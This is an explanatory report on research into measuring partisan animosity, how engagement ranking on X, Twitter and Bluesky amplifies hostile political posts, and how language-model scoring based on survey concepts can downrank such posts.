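# Detecting and downranking partisan animosity in social media feeds

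## What is partisan animosity, and how does a feed decide what people see?

Partisan animosity is dislike of, or hostility towards, people who support the opposing political party. Most social media platforms order a user's posts by how likely the user is to react to them, and critics suspect that this ordering favours posts that attack the other party and so deepens the dislike. Researchers have been testing a remedy in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, scores each political post for hostility, and software moves the high-scoring posts further down the feed without deleting them. Most of the experiments took place in the United States, where two parties dominate and it is clear which is "the other party". *Partisan Animosity as Blame* (Alam and Gill, 2026) cites comparisons that find similarly high hostility in Australia, Canada, France,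 Israel, Spain and Switzerland.

### Dislike, disagreement and rudeness

The review *Interventions to reduce partisan animosity* (2022) defines its subject as "negative thoughts, feelings and behaviours towards a political outgroup", meaning a political group to which a person does not belong. Affective polarisation, a slightly wider idea, is the degree to which partisans feel cold towards the other party and warm towards their own. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, trace it to party membership as a social identity. Psychologists have found that even a trivial division into groups leads people to favour their own group and rate the other less favourably. Party identity is far from trivial, since people acquire it young and rarely change it.

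Partisan animosity is different from disagreement on issues. If Democrats want higher welfare payments and Republicans would rather create jobs, they disagree about policy; they show animosity only if they despise each other. Alam and Gill report that animosity and policy disagreement are only moderately related, and according to Iyengar and colleagues, affective polarisation can even grow while differences over policy shrink. The distinction matters when redesigning a feed, because a feed that hid arguments about welfare would wrongly suppress policy disagreement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) call disagreement and conflict a basic feature of democracy.

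Incivility means expressing oneself rudely, through insults, swearing or abuse. It overlaps with partisan animosity, but each can occur without the other. A football fan who swears at a referee is uncivil but not partisan, while a polite post can argue that the other party's supporters should lose the right to vote. A filter for rude words would flag the fan's swearing but not the polite post.

### The feeling thermometer

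Political scientists mostly measure these feelings with a survey question called the feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. It comes from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters. A Hoover Institution essay that is sceptical of the alarm about polarisation quotes the interviewer's script, which asks about "our political leaders and other people who are in the news". Respondents rating "Republicans" may therefore be thinking more of politicians than of ordinary voters. Some newer experiments ask explicitly about people who belong to the other party.

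Researchers use the ratings to measure either how warmly people feel towards the other party or the gap between that and their warmth towards their own party. Iyengar and colleagues use the gap. In the national survey, it grew from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people's ratings of the other party fell.

The gap between a person's ratings of the two parties can shrink even when they like the other party no better. If a Democrat rates Democrats at 75 and Republicans at 25, and a scandal then lowers the first rating to 65, the gap shrinks from 50 to 40. Between 2012 and 2016, the national gap narrowed because Americans felt less warmly about their own parties. For this reason *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a study of people's feelings before and after a conversation with a chatbot, uses warmth towards the other party as its main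 measure and also reports the gap. Warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 degrees and warmth towards one's own fell by about 1.1, while the gap went from 53.4 to 47.2 among Democrats and from 45.1 to 39.9 among Republicans. Most of the narrowing came from warmer feelings towards the other party, which the gap alone could not have shown. A two-degree change in warmth and a two-degree change in the gap are different results, so a reader comparing experiments has to check which measure the researchers used.

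People can exaggerate their hostility in surveys, but their behaviour offers some check. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose between two high-school students for a scholarship, and about 80% of partisans on each side picked the student from their own party. Even when the student from the other party had clearly better grades, the chance that a partisan would choose that student never exceeded 30%. Surveys also commonly ask how people would feel if their child married someone from the other party. In 1960 only 4–5% said they would be upset; by 2010 a third of Democrats and half of Republicans did. But opposition falls sharply when the question adds that the future in-law rarely talks about politics, so part of what looks like hatred of the other party is a wish to avoid political talk in the family.

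### Hostile people and hostile posts

A thermometer rating describes a person, while a language model's scores describe a text, and the two can differ. Someone who rates the other party at 5 may never post about politics, and someone who posts a savage attack may do so only because they have learned that attacks attract followers.

The best-known experiment in this field measured partisan animosity in posts separately from readers' feelings. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, scored posts on X, formerly Twitter, for expressions of eight antidemocratic attitudes and forms of partisan animosity (AAPA), such as support for partisan violence. They then asked the people who read the feeds how warm they felt towards the other party. *Science* published the final version in November 2025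 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

The central question is whether reading hostile posts makes people more hostile. Observation alone cannot settle it, because people who already detest the other party may seek out posts that attack it, just as the most polarised viewers are the keenest to watch partisan news. Iyengar and colleagues also cite a finding that affective polarisation in the United States grew most among the people least likely to use the internet. Social media may therefore not be the main cause, but feeds could still contribute. To test whether they do, researchers have to change what people see and measure the effect.

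### How a ranked feed works

X is the usual example because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the version released in 2025 builds the "For You" feed, which X ranks for each user.

The system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers whose posts resemble what the user has liked. It removes posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a machine-learning model predicts the probability that the user will take each of 15 actions, such as liking, reposting or replying. The system combines these probabilities into one score, adjusts it, sorts the posts, filters out material such as spam, and adds advertisements.

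The combining step is a weighted sum. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write it as

S = Σ wₖ pₖ

where pₖ is the predicted probability of action k and wₖ is the weight that the platform gives to that action. In the weights that X released in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so that one expected reply was worth 27 expected likes. Predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested", counts heavily against a post, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out.

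The table compares two hypothetical posts, using invented probabilities. One is a photograph of a newly reopened bridge, and the other calls the opposing party's voters traitors. The table first uses X's 2023 weights, then lowers the reply weight to 5.0 and keeps the other two weights the same. Li and Gao give 5.0 as the reply weight among those X published in August 2026.

| | Bridge photograph | "Traitors" post |
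|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (invented) | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Chance of a repost (invented) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Chance of a reply (invented) | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Score with reply weight 13.5 | 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.135 = 0.265 | 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.33 |
| Score with reply weight 5.0 | 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.18 | 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.10 = 0.16 |

With the older reply weight, the attack ranks above the photograph, although the user is more than three times as likely to like the photograph. With the newer weight, the photograph ranks first. The predictions are the same in both cases. Only the weight the platform gives a reply has changed, and platforms often revise such weights. The score treats a furious reply the same as a friendly one, and it doesn't account for how a post affects the reader's opinion of other people.

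*Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a commentary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that real platforms add user surveys, moderation signals and penalties for certain content to the formula, each with its own weight. It concludes that no feed is neutral, because any set of weights favours some posts over others. Outsiders usually cannot see the weights. In the 2025 code that Bekavac and Mayer audited, for example, all 30 were set to a placeholder value of zero.

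The natural comparison for a ranked feed is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without making predictions. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and a chronological feed meets that requirement. Researchers also use it as a baseline for measuring amplification, meaning how much more of a certain kind of post the ranked feed shows. The comparison is slightly imperfect because the two feeds on X differ in their pool of posts as well as their order. Only the ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. A chronological feed also favours the accounts that post most often.

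### Moving down, removing, labelling

A platform can reduce people's exposure to a kind of post in several ways. Downranking moves the post lower in the feed, where users can still find it if they scroll far enough. Removal takes it out of the feed or off the platform. A warning label leaves the post available and adds a notice. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, tested a version of each on a prepared feed of political posts. In the removal version, they replaced the removed posts with other posts.

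Downranking is already routine. In the code defaults that Bekavac and Mayer found, X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author and by 0.75 again if it is a reply, so a reply from an unfollowed author keeps 56% of its original score. The research on partisan animosity is new in what triggers the penalty. Chenyan Jia, who worked on both the prepared-feed study and the experiment on X, told Northeastern University's news service that "we didn't remove anything", because removal might raise concerns about censorship. Downranking does differ from removal, but only in degree. People rarely scroll to the bottom, and in the experiment on X downranking cut participants' exposure to the targeted posts by 91.2% compared with the control group.

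### Reading the experiments

A few technical terms recur in the evidence. In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets the altered feed and who keeps the ordinary one, so any difference between the groups larger than luck would produce must come from the feed. Preregistration means researchers file their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the results, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable finding afterwards. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and gives researchers a common unit for comparing effects measured on different scales.

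In a randomised, preregistered experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, participants whose feeds moved hostile posts down ended up 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). The interval narrowly excludes zero, which favours a real warming, but the data are consistent with both a change of four degrees and one too small to matter. Stray and colleagues combine thermometer ratings with questions about social distance, so they report their main effect in standard deviations. If thermometer ratings had a hypothetical standard deviation of 25 degrees, a shift of 2.5 degrees would be 0.1 standard deviations.

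### What the case for downranking assumes

The argument for downranking hostile posts begins with the claim that engagement ranking favours them. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports more toxic and polarising content in X's ranked feed than in its chronological one, and Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a similar problem with outrage. If this claim were false, downranking could still work, since hostile posts can do harm whatever their source, but the charge that platforms are making the problem worse would lose its basis.

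The remedy depends on the remaining claims. A classifier has to find hostile posts about as well as trained people would, without treating one party's supporters more harshly than the other's. Moving those posts down the feed has to make readers feel warmer towards the other party, by enough and for long enough to be worth the trouble. And the downsides have to be tolerable, both for platforms that depend on engagement and for the people whose political speech reaches fewer readers.

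## Does engagement ranking amplify hostile political posts?

Researchers measure amplification by comparing the share of hostile posts in a ranked feed with the share in another feed that the same person could have seen at the same moment. If 30% of posts in the ranked feed and 20% in the comparison feed are hostile, ranking has raised the share by 10 percentage points, a relative increase of 50%.

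### Why the comparison feed matters

The result depends as much on the comparison feed as on the ranked one. Suppose 10 of every 100 posts on the platform are hostile, compared with 20 of every 100 in a user's chronological feed, because the user follows several angry commentators, and 30 of every 100 in the user's ranked feed. The ranked feed then has three times the platform's rate of hostile posts, but half of the excess comes from the accounts the user chose to follow.

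Most audits therefore use the chronological feed of followed accounts, which holds that choice constant. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) point out weaknesses in this method in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. People tend to follow accounts that the ranker has shown them, so over time the ranker shapes the chronological feed too. And if people learn to write angrier posts because those posts get seen, both feeds become angrier and the comparison misses the change. Either effect would make the measured amplification too small. But users might want more hostile posts than they can ask for by following accounts, in which case the extra hostility would be what they prefer.

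It also matters whose feeds researchers collect. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter's ranker made visible, describes a common objection to audits that use automated accounts: a ranker responds to its users' behaviour, so the feed it produces for an automated account cannot show what it adds to a person's feed. Huszár and colleagues avoided this problem by working with Twitter to test its ranker on about two million real users. The ranked feed favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but the researchers found no evidence that it amplified accounts belonging to extreme political groups. The test leaves open whether the ranker amplified hostile posts, because it compared accounts by their politics, which do not determine whether a given post is hostile.

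### The early evidence from sharing

Before researchers could compare feeds, they mostly measured how often posts were shared. The best-known example is *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), who analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the opposing party roughly twice as often as posts about the author's own party. Each additional word referring to the opposing party was associated with 67% higher odds of a share.

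That result shows which posts spread, but not how much the ranker contributes. People who choose to follow combative politicians will share combative posts in any feed, including a chronological one. Milli and colleagues criticize the observational studies in general for this reason and call the replications mixed. The replications they cite retested a related claim, that moral and emotional words help posts spread, so those results do not directly confirm or undermine the finding about the other party.

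### Twitter's two feeds in 2023

Milli and colleagues collected both a ranked and a chronological feed for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, and *PNAS Nexus* published the final version of the study in 2025. The participants were US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed while an overlay hid the page. For the chronological feed, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed.

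Each participant then judged all these tweets in random order. For every tweet, they reported which emotions the author expressed, which emotions they felt, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also reported whether the author expressed animosity towards a political out-group, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side. The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds.

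| Outcome | Ranked minus chronological, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Animosity towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Strength of partisan leaning | +0.24 |
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Reader's feeling towards the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling towards their own side | +0.08 |
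| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

This is the most direct evidence that an engagement ranker on a large platform amplified hostility between parties. The researchers tested 26 outcomes, and every result that was significant at the usual 5% level remained significant after a much stricter correction for the number of tests. Because partisans might see hostility where others would not, the researchers also put the same questions about the tweets' content to GPT-4, a large language model, and got a similar pattern.

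The bottom row of the table is relevant to whether users simply like hostile posts. Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer, but participants valued its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. The ranker's selection of political tweets therefore didn't match what people said they wanted.

A feed built on people's stated wishes would not necessarily be friendlier to the other party. Milli and colleagues simulated one by selecting the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that each participant had most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, but nearly all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly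 from those the ranked feed produced. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and the feed did not fill up with tweets from the reader's own side. That version combined users' wishes with a judgement about hostility, which makes it similar to the downranking this report describes.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than US Twitter users overall. Among participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. Participants also had to consider every tweet, whereas ordinary users scroll past many.

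### Replies and clashing values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on X from September and October 2024. A browser extension collected the "For You" and "Following" feeds of 715 US users, selected to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. The users filled in a standard psychological questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tolerance, tradition and hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts in both feeds for the same values. The ranking was more likely to boost posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

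The researchers measured conflict between the values in a post and the user's own values, though Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) and 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) both present the finding as one about posts that make people angry. A calm post in praise of tradition clashes with the values of a user who cares little for tradition, even if it contains no anger and mentions no party. The study therefore gives only indirect evidence about partisan animosity, and mainly explains how a ranker can end up choosing posts that the user objects to.

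Three of the researchers set out that explanation in an article for The Conversation, which Stuff republished. They first checked whether people follow accounts that clash with their values, and found that they mostly do not. Most of people's reactions are likes, and they engage with plenty of posts that match their values. But their replies often go to posts that clash with their values, and the ranked feed resembles the posts that people reply to.

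Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, so they must carry a lot of weight to have this effect. In X's published weights for 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like (13.5 points versus 0.5). Suppose, for illustration, that those weights still applied in 2024 and that all the other interactions were likes. Out of 100 interactions, the 6.8 replies would contribute 6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8 points and the 93.2 likes would contribute 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6, so about two thirds of the total would come from replies.

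The amplified content was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to Democrats replying more often to posts they object to, which strengthens the feedback loop. Epstein also told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content. That possibility is hard to dismiss, because the ranker tended to promote posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for people and protecting nature. A ranker that favoured those themes for everyone could conflict more with Democrats' values even if nobody replied. The study was observational and did not test the effect of changing the reply weight.

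Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026 by saying that X no longer favours replies in this way. He called the prediction of replies "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait" and said that in July X had begun to boost that prediction 15-fold for posts by friends, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. The lower reply weight that Li and Gao report for August 2026 is consistent with his account. The audits of 2023 and 2024 may therefore overstate how much X amplifies such posts now.

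### A ranker built for an experiment on Bluesky

In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built their own rankers and randomly assigned people to them, whereas Milli's and Epstein's teams had to study a company's ranker from outside. Brady and Doyle's team used Bluesky, a social network similar to X that lets outside developers supply feeds. The study was a registered report, meaning *Nature* sent the plan to referees before the researchers collected the data.

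The researchers enrolled 2,000 Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky and gave each of them one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Participants had to log in twice a day, react to or write something at least three times a week, and answer a survey every Sunday. 1,834 participants opened their assigned feed at least once, and 1,475 completed the study. Dropout rates ranged from 17.2% to 21.8% across the three groups, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

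The control group got a chronological feed of posts from across Bluesky, whereas the baseline in the Twitter and X studies used only posts from accounts the participant followed. The researchers found that the control feed's content closely matched what people were posting across English-language Bluesky. In this experiment, amplification therefore means roughly that a feed shows more of a type of post than is normal for the platform.

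The second group got an engagement-based feed modelled on those of the large platforms. The software gathered the posts with the most reactions in the past day and week, picked out those most similar to posts the participant had liked, and sorted them by predicted engagement.

The third group got what the researchers call a "diversified extremity" feed. It also began with popular posts and predicted engagement, but it adjusted the scores of political posts in three ways:

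- It lowered posts that a classifier judged likely to be toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.
- It raised posts that a classifier judged constructive, meaning that they made specific or well-reasoned points without provocation.
- It lowered posts by "super-posters", people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours. About 1% of users post that often, and the count started again each day.

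In a pilot, the researchers used this formula for the first two adjustments:

score = [0.965 × P(toxic) + 1.02 × P(constructive)] ÷ [P(toxic) + P(constructive)] × ln(likes)

P is the classifier's probability and ln is the natural logarithm. The adjustment is small in the researchers' examples. A post insulting a journalist has a toxicity of 0.823 and a constructiveness of 0.146, so the formula multiplies the logarithm of its likes by 0.973. A post arguing for a basic income has a toxicity of 0.015 and a constructiveness of 0.743, which gives a multiplier of 1.019. If the basic-income post has 1,000 likes, the insulting post needs about 1,380 to get the same score.

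The feed turns down politically extreme people indirectly, on the theory that they post a great deal and are often toxic. Its formula does not measure how far left or right an account is. William Brady told Kellogg Insight, in *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), that "we're not making any kind of top-down decision about content itself". That describes the rule about super-posters well enough, but a penalty for toxic political posts is a decision about content. The researchers were still calling this feed "representative" when their plan was peer reviewed. In the published reviews, one referee pointed out that a random sample of political posts would be more representative, and another that such a sample might be the most polarising feed of all.

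#### What people saw

The engagement feed showed more moral outrage and more politics than the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) puts the increase at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight, the magazine of Northwestern's business school, gives 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% figure may describe outrage better than politics. The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement feed but still contained more group-related, moral and emotional content than Bluesky as a whole.

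Percentage increases like these can make a change seem larger than it is when the starting amount is small. In the pilot, 2.9% of ordinary Bluesky posts were toxic, compared with 4.3% of the 250 most-liked posts. That is a 49% increase, but fewer than four extra toxic posts in 250.

The growth after the election coincided with an influx of new users, many of them leaving X. In a sample of frequent posters, those who had joined since September 2024 expressed somewhat more moral outrage than those who had joined earlier, but no more toxicity. All three feeds drew on the same changing platform, so the comparison between groups is still fair. But the amplification figures come from an unusual two months on a left-leaning network.

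Toxicity is also a rough proxy for partisan animosity. One post the researchers list as toxic is a profane celebration of an improvement to the interface of Blender, a 3D graphics program. Their first classifier for group-related content agreed with human coders only 62% of the time, and they replaced it with a language model that agreed 80% of the time.

The diversified feed showed slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, even though its formula rewarded such content. Super-posters wrote more constructive posts than other people, as well as more toxic ones, and downranking their posts reduced both. About a tenth of the posts that the classifier called constructive also expressed moral outrage, and the engagement feed amplified outrage.

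#### What people believed about others

On a 100-point scale, participants with the engagement feed rated toxic political posts as about five points less acceptable to others than the chronological group did, both before and after the election. As a result, they thought their network was less tolerant of toxic posts than it really was. (One quotation in Northwestern's account reverses this, but the supplementary data support Kellogg Insight's version.) The researchers had expected instead that people who saw more toxic posts would come to think them normal. Brady suggests that toxic posts draw visible criticism, so people who see the fights conclude that the community disapproves. The diversified feed made perceptions more accurate.

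Before the election, the engagement feed contained more toxic posts than the chronological feed, but participants who used it gave a lower estimate of how common such posts were on Bluesky, by 3.75 percentage points. Both groups guessed far too high, and the chronological group overestimated the toxic share by roughly 30 points. An extra percentage point or two of toxic posts in a feed can hardly explain an error that large.

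As expected, participants with the engagement feed came to perceive more animosity, meaning they thought people in their own network disliked the other party more, especially after the election. As an exploratory measure, the researchers also asked participants to rate their own feelings toward the other party on a thermometer scale, but neither of Northwestern's accounts reports that the feeds changed these ratings. On six political issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, the feeds changed how extreme people's opinions were by about one point in 100 at most, and none of the differences was significant.

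#### Enjoyment and behaviour

After the election, participants with the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed did. The three groups logged in about equally often. The engagement feed did not lead people to post, like or share more hostile material, and in one supplementary analysis its users engaged with toxic content slightly less than the chronological group did. Kellogg Insight reports that hardly anyone in the study engaged with such content.

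### Three possible causes

Hostile posts could rise in a ranked feed because users in general react more to hostility, because a few extreme accounts produce most of the hostility and attract most of the attention, or because the ranker counts angry replies as a sign of interest. These causes can operate together, but they need different remedies.

The main evidence for the idea that users in general react more to hostility is the sharing data of Rathje and colleagues. In the Bluesky experiment, ordinary participants saw more toxic posts but did not react to them more, which counts against the simplest version of this idea. Epstein and colleagues also found that most reactions are likes and that people like many posts that match their values. Hostile posts can still get a disproportionate number of shares if a minority of users does most of the sharing.

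The explanation from extreme accounts centers on that minority. Brady argues that small groups post most of the extreme content and supply most of the reactions to it, and that a ranker then treats their reactions as a sign that the content is popular with everyone. A result from Bluesky fits this well. At the peak, 15.8% of the posts that feeds showed from strangers were toxic, compared with 10.0% of those from accounts that participants followed. The feeds had selected the strangers' posts because they were popular across the platform.

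Frequent posting alone cannot explain why the ranked feeds contained more hostility, however, because a chronological feed also favours frequent posters. The posts must also attract reactions. Nor can the diversified feed isolate the effect of super-posters, because it reduced the reach of super-posters and toxic posts at the same time. Huszár and colleagues did not find that Twitter amplified extreme groups, which is another reason for caution, though a very frequent poster need not belong to an extreme group.

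The most specific evidence concerns angry replies. It includes the pattern that Epstein and colleagues found, X's published weights and Bier's admission that the company knew of the problem. Milli and colleagues' finding that people did not want the political tweets chosen for them is consistent with this evidence, since people can reply to a post without wanting more like it. But replies cannot fully explain the amplification, because the popular feed in the Bluesky pilot ranked posts by likes alone and was still more toxic than the platform as a whole, though only by a few posts.

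Angry replies probably explain much of the amplification of hostile posts on X, while activity concentrated among super-posters probably explains more of it on Bluesky. An experiment could separate the two causes by changing only the reply weight for one group of users and only the treatment of super-posters for another. If replies are the main cause, a platform can greatly reduce amplification by changing the reply weight, which X says it has done. Scoring every political post with a language model makes more sense where hostile posts rise for several reasons, because the score depends on the text and not on how the post became popular.

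### What audits can show about attitudes

Milli and colleagues asked people how they felt immediately after reading each tweet, so the drop of 0.17 standard deviations in feelings towards the other side is a momentary reaction. It might fade within minutes or build up over months. Milli and colleagues note that Guess and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's rankers on affective polarisation over a longer period. Epstein and colleagues did not set out to measure feelings towards the other party.

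Brady and colleagues assigned the feeds at random and surveyed people every week, so they could in principle have detected a lasting change. But peer reviewers had warned that about 530 people per feed would be too few to detect an effect on animosity, and the final study kept about 490. One reviewer cited an earlier field experiment with 17,635 participants that found effects on affective polarisation of only 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations. The planned Bluesky study could reliably detect only effects of 0.10 or larger. To find smaller effects, researchers need far more participants or a feed that changes people's exposure much more sharply.

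## How is a post scored, and how does the score move it down the feed?

A feed can sharply cut people's exposure to hostile posts only if software can identify them within seconds. Toxicity classifiers are fast enough, but they detect rudeness rather than partisan animosity. The experiment on X instead drew on political science, where survey designers had already developed precise questions about hostility between parties. A language model then applied the same ideas to posts.

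Jia and colleagues call their method a "societal objective function". An objective function is the quantity an algorithm is designed to maximize or minimize. For an engagement ranker, it is the weighted sum of predicted likes, replies and other actions. Platforms can predict those actions because they record them in vast numbers, but no button records whether a post made someone despise other people. Facebook has asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, but surveys produce far less data than clicks.

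To work around this lack of data, Jia and colleagues choose a concept that social scientists have already defined and tested, write rules people can use to rate posts for that concept, and give the same rules to a language model, which can rate far more posts than people could.

The following invented post, from the week before an election, shows how the scoring works:

> Anyone who votes for the other party is a traitor! If they win on Tuesday, we must not accept the result. I won't have one of them in my house.

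### Eight attitudes from a survey

The concept comes from a survey experiment by Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues (2024), *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*. They tested 25 short treatments, such as videos and quizzes, on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans to see which would make people less hostile to the other party and more committed to democracy. The research on feeds used the attitudes they measured, but not their treatments.

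Before the study began, Voelkel and colleagues named three of the eight attitudes as their main outcomes, namely partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. They added the other five as attitudes they considered potentially harmful to a healthy democracy. The table gives each attitude's meaning, a shortened version of one survey question, and the average among people who received no treatment. The scales run from 0 to 100, and higher numbers are worse.

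| Attitude | Meaning | Example question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of people who support the other party | How warm or cold do you feel towards them? | 68.1 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Support for actions by one's own side that violate fair elections, checks and balances or civil liberties | Should your party reject the results of elections it loses? | 26.5 |
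| Support for partisan violence | Support for one's own side using violence against the other | Would violence by your side be justified if the other party won more races? | 10.8 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to vote for candidates of one's own party who have violated democratic principles | Would you vote for your party's candidate if they said the party should reject elections it loses? | 52.5 |
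| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to the parties working together | Would you like elected representatives of both parties to work together? | 20.9 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful? | 53.5 |
| Social distance | Reluctance to have personal contact with the other party's supporters | Are you comfortable having close friends among them? | 30.7 |
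| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other party's view of the world | Did the other party's president lawfully win the election? | 51.6 |

(Readers who consult Jia and colleagues' own list of these attitudes should know that it puts the example questions for cooperation, distrust and distance next to the wrong attitudes.)

The averages show that most partisans reject undemocratic practices in principle, but many would still vote for a candidate of their own party who engaged in them. This is why support for undemocratic practices and support for undemocratic candidates are separate items.

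A score that adds up all eight attitudes mixes dislike of the other party with threats to democracy, which can rise and fall separately. Voelkel and colleagues checked whether treatments that reduced one attitude also tended to reduce the others, using correlations that run from −1 to 1. Treatments that reduced partisan animosity usually also reduced social distrust (0.73) and social distance (0.71). But their effects on animosity were only weakly correlated with their effects on support for undemocratic practices (0.25) and uncorrelated with their effects on support for violence (−0.02). Academics and practitioners who work on polarisation had predicted correlations of about 0.5 for both.

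Jia and colleagues chose this broad set partly because real feeds involve several competing values. They do not claim it is the only concept that matters or that their version is perfect, and they expect others to refine the rules.

### From what a person believes to what a post promotes

Surveys measure people's attitudes by asking them questions, which isn't possible with a post, so Jia and colleagues rated how much each post would promote an attitude in its audience. In the experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues instead had the language model judge whether a post *expresses* the attitude.

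What a post expresses can differ from what it promotes. A factual report of a mass shooting expresses no hostility to anyone, but it may leave readers more wary of other people. Jia and colleagues' rules for social distance count such events towards a higher rating, while Piccardi and colleagues' prompts do not include them. What a post promotes is harder to judge than what it expresses, because the rater has to guess how readers will react as well as understand the text. Feed designers want to change that reaction, but neither team built its rules from measurements of how readers responded to particular posts.

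The survey questions also depend on the respondent's party, with Democrats answering questions about Republicans and Republicans about Democrats. The prompts for scoring posts name neither party and don't take the reader's party into account. So when Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down in a Democrat's feed, those posts included attacks on both Democrats and Republicans.

Piccardi and colleagues also asked participants the original survey questions before and after the experiment. They used four questions each for practices, candidates, violence and facts, two each for cooperation and distance, and one for trust. "Support for partisan violence" can therefore mean either a property of a post or a participant's survey answer.

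### Rating each attitude from 1 to 3

Jia and colleagues first scored posts by hand. They collected 10,000 political posts that had appeared on public Facebook pages in January 2023 and chose 405 with widely varying numbers of likes, shares and comments. Two members of the team rated each of the 405 on all eight attitudes. A rating of 1 meant the attitude was absent, 2 that it was present to some degree and 3 that it was strongly present. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

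To make the ratings consistent, the two raters wrote a codebook, a set of rules for scoring a text. They took some rules from the survey definitions and added others as they read the posts. For partisan animosity, they looked for partisan name-calling and for emotion or exaggeration. A post got 1 if it had neither, 2 if it had one, and 3 if it had both. The rules for the other attitudes are similar. The table applies them to the invented post.

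| Attitude | What can raise the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 3 |
| Undemocratic practices | Support for such practices; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 3 |
| Partisan violence | Support for violence; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 2 |
| Undemocratic candidates | Support for such candidates; name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | 1 |
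| Opposition to cooperation | Name-calling or words that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration | 3 |
| Social distrust | Name-calling or words that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration | 3 |
| Social distance | Words that increase distance, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; events that harm communities | 2 |
| Biased evaluation of facts | One-sided facts or a political stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration | 3 |
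| **Total** | | **20** |

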